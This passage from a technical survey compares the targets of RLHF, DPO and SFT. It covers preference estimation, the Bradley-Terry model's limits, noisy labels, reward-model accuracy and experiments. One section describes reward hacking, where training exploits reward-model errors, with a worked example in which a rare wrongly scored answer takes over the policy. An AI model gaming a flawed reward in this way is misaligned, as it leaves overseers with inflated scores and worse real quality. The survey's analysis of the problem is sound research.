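When the reward model is adequate but the language model is not, online DPO may not close the gap, even with PILAF. If both models are inadequate and can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. The ranking of the methods depends on which models are inadequate. A large language model trained in full may come close to its target, while one trained only through a small adapter has much less freedom to do so.

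### Disputes over the shared target

Two papers argue that DPO's target differs from RLHF's even without these restrictions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF target gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer and β is large.

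The three-answer example contradicts the claim. At β = 2, the RLHF target is (0.266, 0.444, 0.290), so B is more likely than A although judges prefer A nine times out of ten. Under Yang and colleagues' condition, RLHF and DPO should therefore have different optima. But the substitution that produces DPO uses probabilities relative to the reference model, so it does not require A to be more likely than B. The target multiplies A's reference probability by 2.66 and B's by 0.888, a ratio of 3. DPO raises that ratio to the power β, which gives implied odds of 3² = 9 to 1. These odds match the judges' preferences, so the target still minimises DPO's loss.

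The size of DPO's gradient with respect to the margin depends on how much the margin has changed from the reference model's, not on which answer the reference model prefers. At the start of training it is β/2 for every labelled pair, even when the reference model strongly disfavours the preferred answer. This contradicts a further argument by Yang and colleagues, that the gradient becomes small in such cases and would trap training.

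Their analysis does identify a real limitation of the shared target. The loss can fall while the model continues to favour the answer that judges reject. They acknowledge that RLHF has the same limitation, which follows from the KL penalty. Their remedy adds constraints that make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, which changes the target. Whether this is an improvement depends on the answers being compared. Any one long text is improbable, so the constraints could distort the model badly when judges prefer a long answer to a short one.

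In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare DPO's loss with an ideal loss that averages KL(s ‖ s_θ) over pairs from the trained model and is minimized by the RLHF target. They show that DPO's loss differs from the ideal one by two terms, one from using stored answers and one from the entropy of the labels. They conclude that DPO's target must therefore differ from the RLHF target.

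Two different losses can have the same minimum, so a difference in loss does not imply a difference in target. Changing how often each stored pair appears changes its weight in DPO's loss, but the RLHF target still minimises the loss on each pair separately. The entropy of the labels is constant, so omitting it does not change the optimum. DPO's solutions do differ from the RLHF target when coverage is poor, labels are few or the model is restricted, but the theorem does not depend on any of these conditions.

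The entropy term matters in one version of online DPO, where the loss averages over the model's own answers and the gradient includes the parameters' effect on which answers are sampled. The model can then lower its loss by producing answers whose comparisons are easy to predict. In the three-answer example at β = 1, with one answer in each pair from the reference model, the RLHF target has a loss of 0.476. A model with probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 has a loss of 0.427, because it gives A more often and judges rarely disagree about A. Subtracting the entropy, as in the ideal loss, removes this incentive. The two online DPO methods that Zhang and Ranganath cite remove it by treating the sampled answers as fixed when computing the gradient.

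## Estimating the preference probabilities

RLHF and DPO have the same target distribution only if they use the same preference probabilities. Developers have to estimate these probabilities from labels, usually one per pair, and each method does this differently. The estimates differ in what they can represent, how well they generalize to new answers and how much damage their errors do during training.

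### Four ways to use a label

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r̂(x,y), instead of next-token probabilities. It scores one answer at a time. The amount of training data varies widely. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes open reward models that include an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 2.4 million.

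A pairwise judge takes a prompt and two answers as input and outputs a preference probability directly. Developers can train one on labelled pairs or ask a general language model which answer is better. DPO computes its implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no extra network. SFT on preferred answers does not estimate preference probabilities. Answers that win more often appear more often in the training set, so they have more weight in training.

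| Route | What it reads | Loss when y beats y′ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | one answer | −log σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) | a score for each answer |
| Pairwise judge | both answers | −log p̂(y ≻ y′) | a probability for each pair |
| Implicit reward | one answer | −log σ(βΔ) | a score for each answer, and a trained model |
| SFT on preferred answers | the winner | −log π_θ(y) | a trained model |

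Zhang and Ranganath mention another shortcut for training with win rate, which needs only each answer's average preference against the anchor. A network could learn to predict that average from the answer alone, without the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its predictions would be valid only for the anchor used in the comparisons.

### Order bias in pairwise judges

A judge's verdict on two answers can depend on which it reads first. If it gives y a 70 per cent chance of being preferred when y comes first, it should give y′ a 30 per cent chance when y′ comes first. Judges often violate this rule, but reward models and implicit rewards can't, because they score each answer separately.

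The usual way to correct for answer order is to query the judge twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities for the same answer. Suppose a judge doubles the odds of whichever answer comes first. In the three-answer example, the true odds of A against B are 9 to 1. The judge gives 18 to 1 (0.947) when A comes first and 4.5 to 1 (0.818) when B does. The average is 0.883, which no longer depends on the order but is slightly below the true 0.9. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers 0.9 exactly, because this bias raises A's log-odds when A comes first by the same amount that it lowers them when B does. If the judge gives only a verdict and always picks the first answer, the average is one half, which is appropriate because the verdicts contain no information about the pair.

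Averaging over both orders removes only the effect of position. A judge that favours long answers will favour them in either order. Averaging also doubles the number of comparisons, which is already large. Ranking 16 answers by judging every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 with both orders, while a reward model needs 16 scores.

### What a reward cannot represent

A pairwise judge can output any probability for any pair, but a reward model or an implicit reward has to fit all pairs with one number per answer. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what this restriction costs. Write f(y, y′) for the log-odds that y beats y′. If f is a difference of rewards, then going round any three answers brings one back to the start:

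f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three answers, then setting the reward of y to f(y, y₀), for any fixed answer y₀, reproduces every preference.

A cycle breaks the condition, but so can preferences with a perfectly consistent order. In an earlier example, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.60, B to C with probability 0.70 and A to C with probability 0.65. The log-odds are 0.405 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C and −0.619 for C over A. They add up to 0.634 instead of zero. If the data compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit is wrong about all of them:

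| Comparison | True probability | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.552 |
| B over C | 0.700 | 0.652 |
| A over C | 0.650 | 0.698 |

Wills and colleagues measure the overall departure by the triangle-curl, I, the average of the squared sum when three answers are drawn independently from the data source. If A, B and C are equally common, the three draws are all different two ninths of the time, and the sum is zero otherwise, so I = 0.634² × 2/9 = 0.089.

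#### The bounds

The excess loss of a reward model is its logistic loss minus the loss of an estimator that knows every true probability. For the best model in a given class, Wills and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≤ E/8 + I/24.

Here E is a mean squared error. It measures how closely the class can match the reward differences that best approximate the true log-odds. If the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, there is also a lower bound:

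excess loss ≥ δ² I/6.

In the example, the class contains every possible reward, so E is zero. The bounds put the excess loss between 0.0013 and 0.0037, and the fit in the table has an excess loss of 0.0034.

A larger network can reduce E, but I depends only on the judges, so more parameters or labels cannot remove it, whether the score comes from a separate reward model or from DPO. The guarantee for E is weak in practice. Wills and colleagues bound E for a standard type of network with inputs of dimension d, but when d is large, the bound shrinks very slowly as the network grows. With 1,000 dimensions and the smoothest rewards their theorem covers, doubling both the depth and the width lowers the bound by only about half a per cent. Using n labels adds two terms, one for the flexibility of the network and one proportional to 1/√n.

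### Contextual preference accuracy

A higher loss need not mean worse decisions. The fit in the table above misjudges every probability but orders all three answers correctly. Wills and colleagues therefore also study contextual preference accuracy (CPA), which is the share of comparisons that the model's score predicts correctly, with half credit for ties. For DPO, the score favours y over y′ when

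π_θ(y)/π_θ(y′) > π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′),

so CPA measures how often training has shifted probability towards the preferred answer, relative to the other. The shortfall from the best possible CPA is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, this bound allows a loss of 8 percentage points, and the actual loss is zero.

With other consistent orders, the Bradley-Terry fit can be less accurate. Suppose judges prefer G to H with probability 0.55, G to J with probability 0.55 and H to J with probability 0.95. G is preferred to both alternatives, but H's large margin over J gives H the highest reward in the fit, which estimates only a 39 per cent chance that G is preferred to H. On pairs of different answers, the fit's accuracy is 65 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for an estimator that uses the true order.

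Unlike CPA, ranking accuracy measures how often the preferred answer has the higher probability outright. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods often raised ranking accuracy only modestly, which Wills and colleagues attribute partly to the influence of the reference model. In the three-answer example, this influence is strong enough that the RLHF target for β = 2, discussed in the previous section, puts only one of the three pairs in the right order. The CPA is still perfect because each preferred answer has become more probable relative to its rival. Low ranking accuracy can therefore come from the target rather than a failure of training, and later work has mostly tested the implicit reward instead.

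CPA does not replace win rate either. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.101, 0.500 and 0.399 to A, B and C has perfect CPA because it has moved in the right direction on every pair, but its win rate against the reference model is only 0.5005.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Pooling labels from different people is a common source of preferences that no reward fits. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

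A test on synthetic data used two sets of judges, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not, constructed so that the same Bradley-Terry model fit both best. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned rewards approached that best fit for both sets. The average error in the preference probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the judges who followed the model, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the others.

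Pukdee and colleagues also suggest that dependence between the winning and losing answers is a warning sign that Bradley-Terry may be wrong. The model holds exactly if the two answers to a prompt come independently from separate sources, as with the Olmo 3 pairs. It may fail if someone produced the winner by editing the loser, which makes the two strongly dependent. However, dependence doesn't prove that the model is wrong. In the three-answer example, the winner and loser of a random pair are dependent, yet Bradley-Terry holds by construction.

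#### Borda counts

When all pairs are compared equally often, the best fit makes each answer's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as its observed ones. In the table above, A's true probabilities sum to 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25, and its fitted ones to 0.552 + 0.698 = 1.25. A higher reward always means a higher sum, so the fitted rewards follow the Borda ranking (by average preference) described earlier. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data whose labels depend on something not in the model's input, such as the labeller's identity.

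In their example, the fitted reward for a college-admissions chatbot is higher for answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, because most of the chatbot's users come from wealthier families. As in the earlier examples, the labels do not record how badly the minority need the information. More generally, the Borda rule replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's rank in that person's ordering, which understates very strong likes and dislikes.

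Except in unusual cases, the fitted rewards rank answers by average utility if the variation between people is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each answer. But comparisons alone do not determine average utility in general. The Borda rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants an answer to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other answer.

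#### Does a richer representation make things worse?

A reward model scores an internal representation of an answer, so it must give the same reward to answers that it represents identically. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging answers that judges treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no reward can fit when they are seen through the representation. Dong and colleagues argue that a richer representation reduces the embedding loss but reveals more preference cycles, so an intermediate level of detail can be best.

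The paper's own example casts doubt on the practical conclusion. Three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the representation separates all three, the best rewards are equal, every prediction is one half, and the excess loss is 0.057 per pair, all of which is agreement cost. If the representation merges two of the answers, the represented preferences no longer form a cycle. The best prediction is still one half for every pair and the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now embedding loss.

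A reward model need not use all the detail in its representation, so adding detail never raises the lowest loss it could reach. Yet in experiments on synthetic preferences and on ratings of jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with a representation of intermediate size. The preferences alone cannot explain those results, so they must come from imperfect fitting or limits on the rewards.

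#### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that y beats y′ is

Φ( (μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This can fit G, H and J as closely as one likes by giving G a very wide distribution. It still can't represent a cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores.

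They tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A model trained on the mixture gets no information about which criterion a labeller used. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The distributional rows use the version with fixed scores, and all figures are percentages.

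| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, average score | both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, lowest 1 per cent of scores | both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Ranking answers by a pessimistic score instead of the average score cut failures by more than half without reducing accuracy further. This works because an answer that is helpful but harmful scores high under some labels and low under others. The model trained only on harmlessness labels failed far less often still, but was useless for judging helpfulness.

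### Wrong labels

Labellers also make mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the pairs in real datasets are noisy. In their model, each label flips with probability ε, so a true preference probability p appears in the data as

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With ε = 0.2, the three probabilities in the three-answer example fall from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.931 to 0.74, 0.56 and 0.759. The ranking stays the same, but the log-odds of A over B drop from 2.20 to 1.05. An RLHF model trained on these labels stays closer to the reference model, much as it would with a larger β. The noisy log-odds also no longer sum to zero around the cycle of three answers (the sum is 0.14), so with random mistakes the labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model even when the underlying preferences do.

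Ordinary win rate is more robust because flipping labels with probability ε shrinks every win rate towards one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged. For SFT on preferred answers, the target becomes a mixture of the clean target, with weight 1 − 2ε, and the reference model, with weight 2ε. At ε = 0.2, the reference model makes up 40 per cent of the mixture.

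Wang and colleagues correct for noise by building the flips into the loss. Up to a constant, their loss for a reward gap g in favour of the labelled winner is

−log[ (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g) ].

The ordinary loss has its largest gradient on pairs whose label disagrees most strongly with the model's prediction, and those pairs are often mislabelled. With the corrected loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero on such pairs. At ε = 0.2, it peaks at a third of the ordinary maximum, when the model scores the labelled loser slightly higher than the labelled winner. The same correction works for DPO, where the gap is the difference in implicit reward, and both versions outperformed earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

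The true ε is unknown, so developers have to guess it. Wang and colleagues prove that guessing too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that every comparison has a certain correct answer. When people disagree, guessing too high means counting some of their disagreement as error. If judges prefer B to C with probability 0.6 and make no mistakes, setting ε to 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.667. If they prefer A to B with probability 0.9, no finite reward gap minimizes the loss at that ε. With only one label per pair, developers cannot tell whether a dissenting label is a mistake or a real difference of opinion.

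### Measured accuracy

Researchers usually test reward models on pairs of answers where the better one is known, and report how often the model picks it. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of judgement. *OSReward* (July 2026) tests AI judges of whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 per cent of the time, just short of the 90 per cent that *OSReward* gives as a common working requirement for training. The other models scored up to twenty points lower, although the largest open-weight judges came within four points of Claude.

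It is harder to predict which answer a particular user would prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) tests models on this task, and none reached 76 per cent accuracy in any of three subject areas. Larger models weren't always more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three areas. An oracle test on the same benchmark reached near-perfect accuracy, so ambiguous labels don't explain the models' lower scores.

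Ambiguity can explain much of the low accuracy on ordinary preference data. If one answer is preferred with probability p, the best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p. In the three-answer example, even an estimator that knows every true probability scores only 70 per cent on pairs of different answers from the reference model, because most of those pairs compare B with C.

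A reward model's performance also depends on its training data. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons relabelled by a stronger reward model. The version trained on UltraFeedback itself scored 82.2 per cent. The one trained on SHP, another public dataset, scored 78.4, and the two trained on datasets that emphasise safety scored 74.0 and 74.8.

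Part of the explanation is what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test answers. Both safety datasets had much lower connectivity to the test set than SHP. UltraFeedback also had lower connectivity than SHP but did better. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its larger reward gaps, which small errors in the rewards are less likely to reverse.

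#### Explicit and implicit rewards

A reward model and DPO can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same logistic loss, yet their scores generalise differently. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared them on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On familiar data the two were about equally accurate, with the reward model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On data from other sources, the reward model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of experiments, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

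The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the new answers. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the model that scores answers must also learn to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refutes this with a task whose answers are easy to check but hard to write. Each prompt described a network of points, and a correct answer listed a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward, but the same model produced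 no correct routes.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer is one token long and training changes only the model's last layer, which holds a separate set of weights for each token. An explicit reward applies a single set of weights to the model's internal representation of the whole answer, so training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" also raises the score of "Sure" if the model represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly. For the implicit reward, the same training pair changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The relative probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" do not change, so accuracy on unseen words remains at 50 per cent however long training continues.

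With longer answers, the effect can reverse. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of other phrases that could appear in its place, including ones with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four phrasings of each. Both were always correct on those phrasings. On new phrasings, the explicit reward was still always correct, but the implicit reward was correct about 2 per cent of the time.

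Real datasets gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
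| Mathematics | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward does much better than the implicit reward when the wording is new, but not when the subject is new. After training on chat, it did ten points worse than the implicit reward on mathematics and code, a result that Razin and colleagues don't explain. This result also qualifies the finding of Lin and colleagues, whose unfamiliar data came mostly from other chat and summarisation sets, where answers differ more in wording and source than in subject. A developer choosing between the two rewards therefore needs to know whether new data will differ mainly in wording or in subject.

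### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while the targets of RLHF and DPO also depend on how far apart they are. Doubling every reward in the three-answer example leaves accuracy unchanged, but at β = 1 it changes the RLHF target from (0.540, 0.300, 0.160) to (0.923, 0.057, 0.020).

An estimator is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, the first answer wins 70 per cent of the time. Doubled rewards give overconfident estimates, such as 0.988 instead of 0.9 for A's chance of beating B. If all the rewards are too large by the same factor, a developer can estimate the factor from held-out comparisons and divide the rewards by it, or multiply β by it, which has the same effect on the target. No single correction works if the reward model is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others. The target then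 moves too far from the reference model on the first group of prompts and not far enough on the second. Calibration also suffers when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences poorly, and rescaling cannot fix this. The remaining error of 0.066 in the synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues is an example.

The spread of the rewards also affects training speed. In earlier work, Razin and colleagues proved that when a model's answers to a prompt all get similar rewards, the policy gradient is small and progress is slow. In the three-answer example, the first update raises A's logit by 0.214 with the true rewards. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 0.10, 0.05 and 0 orders every pair correctly but raises A's logit by only 0.0065, about 33 times less. A higher learning rate would make up for rewards that are uniformly small, but would not help where the reward model separates answers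 clearly on some prompts and barely at all on others.

The relevant spread is over the answers the language model currently gives, so the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly. When training steps are limited, a less accurate reward model may produce a better result if it separates common answers well. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, explicit rewards separated answers more widely than implicit ones in every test, even after rescaling. On familiar chat data, the rescaled separation was 1.01 for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. This wider separation is a second possible advantage of RLHF over methods that use the implicit reward to label new answers.

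### When training exploits the estimator's errors

Benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning searches for answers with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are high only because the reward model is wrong. As training continues, the estimated reward keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, they found that the gap between estimated and true reward follows smooth curves as optimisation pressure increases.

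An error in the reward for one rare answer is enough to distort the RLHF target when β is small. This example adds a fourth answer, X, to the earlier three. The reference model gives X about once in a thousand attempts, and even C beats it at odds of 10 to 1. The reward model is exactly right about A, B and C but gives X a reward of 4, above A's 2.603. The table shows how the RLHF target changes as β falls. Win rates use the true preferences, and the anchor is A, B and C in their original proportions.

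| β | Probability of A | Probability of X | Average estimated reward | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.021 | 1.58 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.131 | 2.63 | 0.740 |
| 0.25 | 0.272 | 0.728 | 3.62 | 0.287 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 0.068 |

Only about one pair in 500 from the reference model includes X, so the mistake would barely lower accuracy measured on such pairs. The estimated reward rises at every step, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either. Only new comparisons of the trained model's own answers would show the fall in win rate. A reward model can therefore score highly on a benchmark, or meet a requirement such as 90 per cent accuracy, and still be unsafe to optimise against if its errors include very high scores for rare answers.

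The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping rare answers rare, and in the table a β of 0.5 is about right. The best value depends on the size of the largest errors, which developers don't know in advance. Pessimistic scores, such as the lower end of a distributional estimate or the lowest of several models' scores, help if the estimates for X are uncertain, but not if every version of the estimator makes the same mistake. Collecting new labels during training, as in online DPO, addresses the error directly, because once the model gives X 13 per cent of the time, about a quarter of the answer pairs to be labelled include X.

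## What experiments show, and what the three questions leave out

The target distributions describe what each method would produce if training succeeded completely. Zhang and Ranganath tested how close real training comes to them. RLHF has better theoretical properties than DPO or SFT, but it fell well short of its predicted win rate. Other experiments suggest that results also depend on whether the model trains on stored answers or on new ones it generates.

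### An experiment with a known judge

With human labels, nobody knows the true preference probabilities, so nobody can calculate what a method should achieve. Zhang and Ranganath avoided this problem by letting a model play the part of the labellers. They carried out the following steps for OpenAssistant and again for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

1. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on all the answers in the dataset, preferred and rejected alike. The result served as the reference model.
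2. They trained another copy of Pythia on the original labels as a pairwise judge, which reached an accuracy of 68.8 per cent. They then multiplied its log-odds by five to make its opinions firmer. This turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.88.
3. The judge relabelled every pair, so its probabilities became the true preference classifier by definition.
4. They fitted two imperfect estimates to the new labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a second pairwise judge.
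5. They trained the reference model with SFT, DPO and PPO.
6. The first judge compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's on 100 test prompts.

The PPO runs covered three choices of h (identity, log and logit), four values of β from 0.001 to 1, and three classifiers (the two imperfect estimates and the first judge itself), for a total of 36 settings per dataset. When the first judge supplies the rewards and h is the identity, PPO trains on the same quantity that the final test measures, apart from the KL penalty, so errors in the preference estimate can't explain a poor result.

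On OpenAssistant, the reward model judged 82.8 per cent of the relabelled pairs correctly and the imperfect judge 80.5 per cent. On the Anthropic data, the reward model scored 81.4 per cent and the imperfect judge 85.2 per cent. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the reward model's lead on OpenAssistant to that dataset's rankings, which suit a Bradley-Terry model. But the first judge relabelled the pairs one at a time, so the new labels need not follow any ranking.

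### Expected and observed win rates

The expected win rate of a target is a weighted average over the reference model's answers:

expected win rate = E[ w(y) q(y) ] / E[ w(y) ].

Here q(y) is the average preference for y, and w(y) is the factor by which the target reweights y. For SFT, w(y) is q(y). For RLHF and DPO, it is the exponential of the average log-odds divided by β. This formula gives the win rates calculated earlier for the three-answer example.

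On OpenAssistant, SFT performed as the formula predicted. DPO did too when β was large, but it fell short when β was small. RLHF fell far short, and lowering β did not steadily raise its win rate as predicted. SFT had the easiest prediction to meet, because its target stays close to the reference model. DPO may have done worse because Zhang and Ranganath chose which saved version of the model to test by its loss on held-out data, which by their own analysis can lead to choosing a worse model.

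One experiment tested whether errors in the reward model were limiting RLHF by replacing it with the perfect classifier and keeping h as the logit. On OpenAssistant, RLHF's win rates fell from between 58.5 and 66.7 per cent to 49.6, 44.3, 53.7 and 46.2 per cent as β rose from 0.001 to 1, so three of the four models did worse than the untrained one.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the RLHF runs dropped the anchor's reward and the others kept it. The test of dropping that term, described earlier, allows a fairer comparison. With the anchor's reward kept, the fitted reward model averages 64.0 per cent over the four values of β on OpenAssistant and 58.0 per cent on the Anthropic data, while the perfect classifier averages 48.4 and 49.0 per cent.

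The size of the rewards is a more likely cause. If the judge originally gave an answer a 90 per cent chance of winning, the sharpened log-odds are 11, and rewards this large can destabilise PPO. With the identity, the rewards stay between 0 and 1, and the perfect classifier averages 59.3 per cent on OpenAssistant and 61.3 per cent on the Anthropic data.

### Which choices predicted the win rate

The table summarises all 72 PPO settings. Each entry is the percentage win rate against the reference model, averaged over the four values of β.

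| Dataset | Classifier | log | logit | identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | pairwise judge | 53.9 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| Anthropic | reward model | 40.1 | 64.6 | 63.0 |
| Anthropic | perfect | 44.7 | 49.0 | 61.3 |
| OpenAssistant | pairwise judge | 59.8 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| OpenAssistant | reward model | 60.4 | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| OpenAssistant | perfect | 58.9 | 48.4 | 59.3 |

RLHF, which combines a reward model with the logit, had the highest average on both datasets. It also had the best single result on each in the main comparison, 70.5 per cent on the Anthropic data and 66.7 per cent on OpenAssistant, though other settings came within a percentage point on both. Its results were therefore more disappointing when compared with its target than with closely related methods.

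Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimisation matters more than any choice that affects the target. Their main evidence comes from significance tests in which training loss predicted win rate (p = 0.00008), but the classifier (p = 0.968) and β (p = 0.133) did not. Comparisons between the three choices of h gave p-values from 0.54 to 0.87.

The published win rates only partly support this conclusion. Better classifiers did not help, since the perfect one averaged 53.6 per cent over both datasets, compared with 57.6 for the reward model and 58.0 for the pairwise judge. The test for β is designed to detect a steady trend, but the average win rate peaks at β = 0.1, with 56.5 per cent at 0.001, 56.2 at 0.01, 59.8 at 0.1 and 53.1 at 1. Reward hacking could produce this pattern, because a very small β lets the model exploit errors in the estimate. However, the perfect classifier has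 no errors to exploit and its win rate also drops at the smallest β, from 57.6 to 50.6 per cent, so that drop must come from training.

The better choice of h seems to depend on the dataset. The identity beats the log in 11 of 12 settings on the Anthropic data, while the log beats the identity in 9 of 12 on OpenAssistant. These differences look less like chance than the reported tests suggest. Applying the same type of test (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) to all 24 published win rates for each choice of h gives a p-value of about 0.01.

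Training loss and win rate are linked, but only moderately. With 72 settings, the reported p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45, so the ranking by loss explains roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranking by win rate. Both h and β also change the scale of the loss, so Zhang and Ranganath were surprised to find an overall trend. Unlike h or β, training loss is an outcome of the run, so a run that goes wrong will often have both a high loss and a low win rate, whatever the cause.

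On the Anthropic data, the same win rate of 69.94 per cent, with the same standard error of 0.99, appears three times, across two classifiers and three values of β. This may be a copying error, or the three models may have collapsed to the same few answers.

The study is also narrow. It used one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, with a learning rate chosen from three values on OpenAssistant and the software's default settings for nearly everything else. On OpenAssistant, the standard errors at small β often exceed 3 points. The experiment shows that a better target does not guarantee a better model, but it can't show how reinforcement learning would have performed if it had been tuned well.

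### DPO against online training

Earlier comparisons of PPO and DPO had mixed results. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO was better, while Ivison and colleagues found that the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that in the second study, better preference data improved performance by 8 per cent, while replacing DPO with PPO improved it by only 2.5 per cent. But replacing ordinary DPO with PPO changes both the algorithm and the source of the training answers. More recent experiments separate the effects of these two changes.

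#### Stored and fresh answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that generated the answers. In offline DPO, the original model generated all the answers. In online DPO, the latest model generated new ones at every step. In semi-online versions, they updated the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained a model with GRPO, always on fresh answers.

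The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The same reward model scored the answers for every method, and DPO paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
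|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

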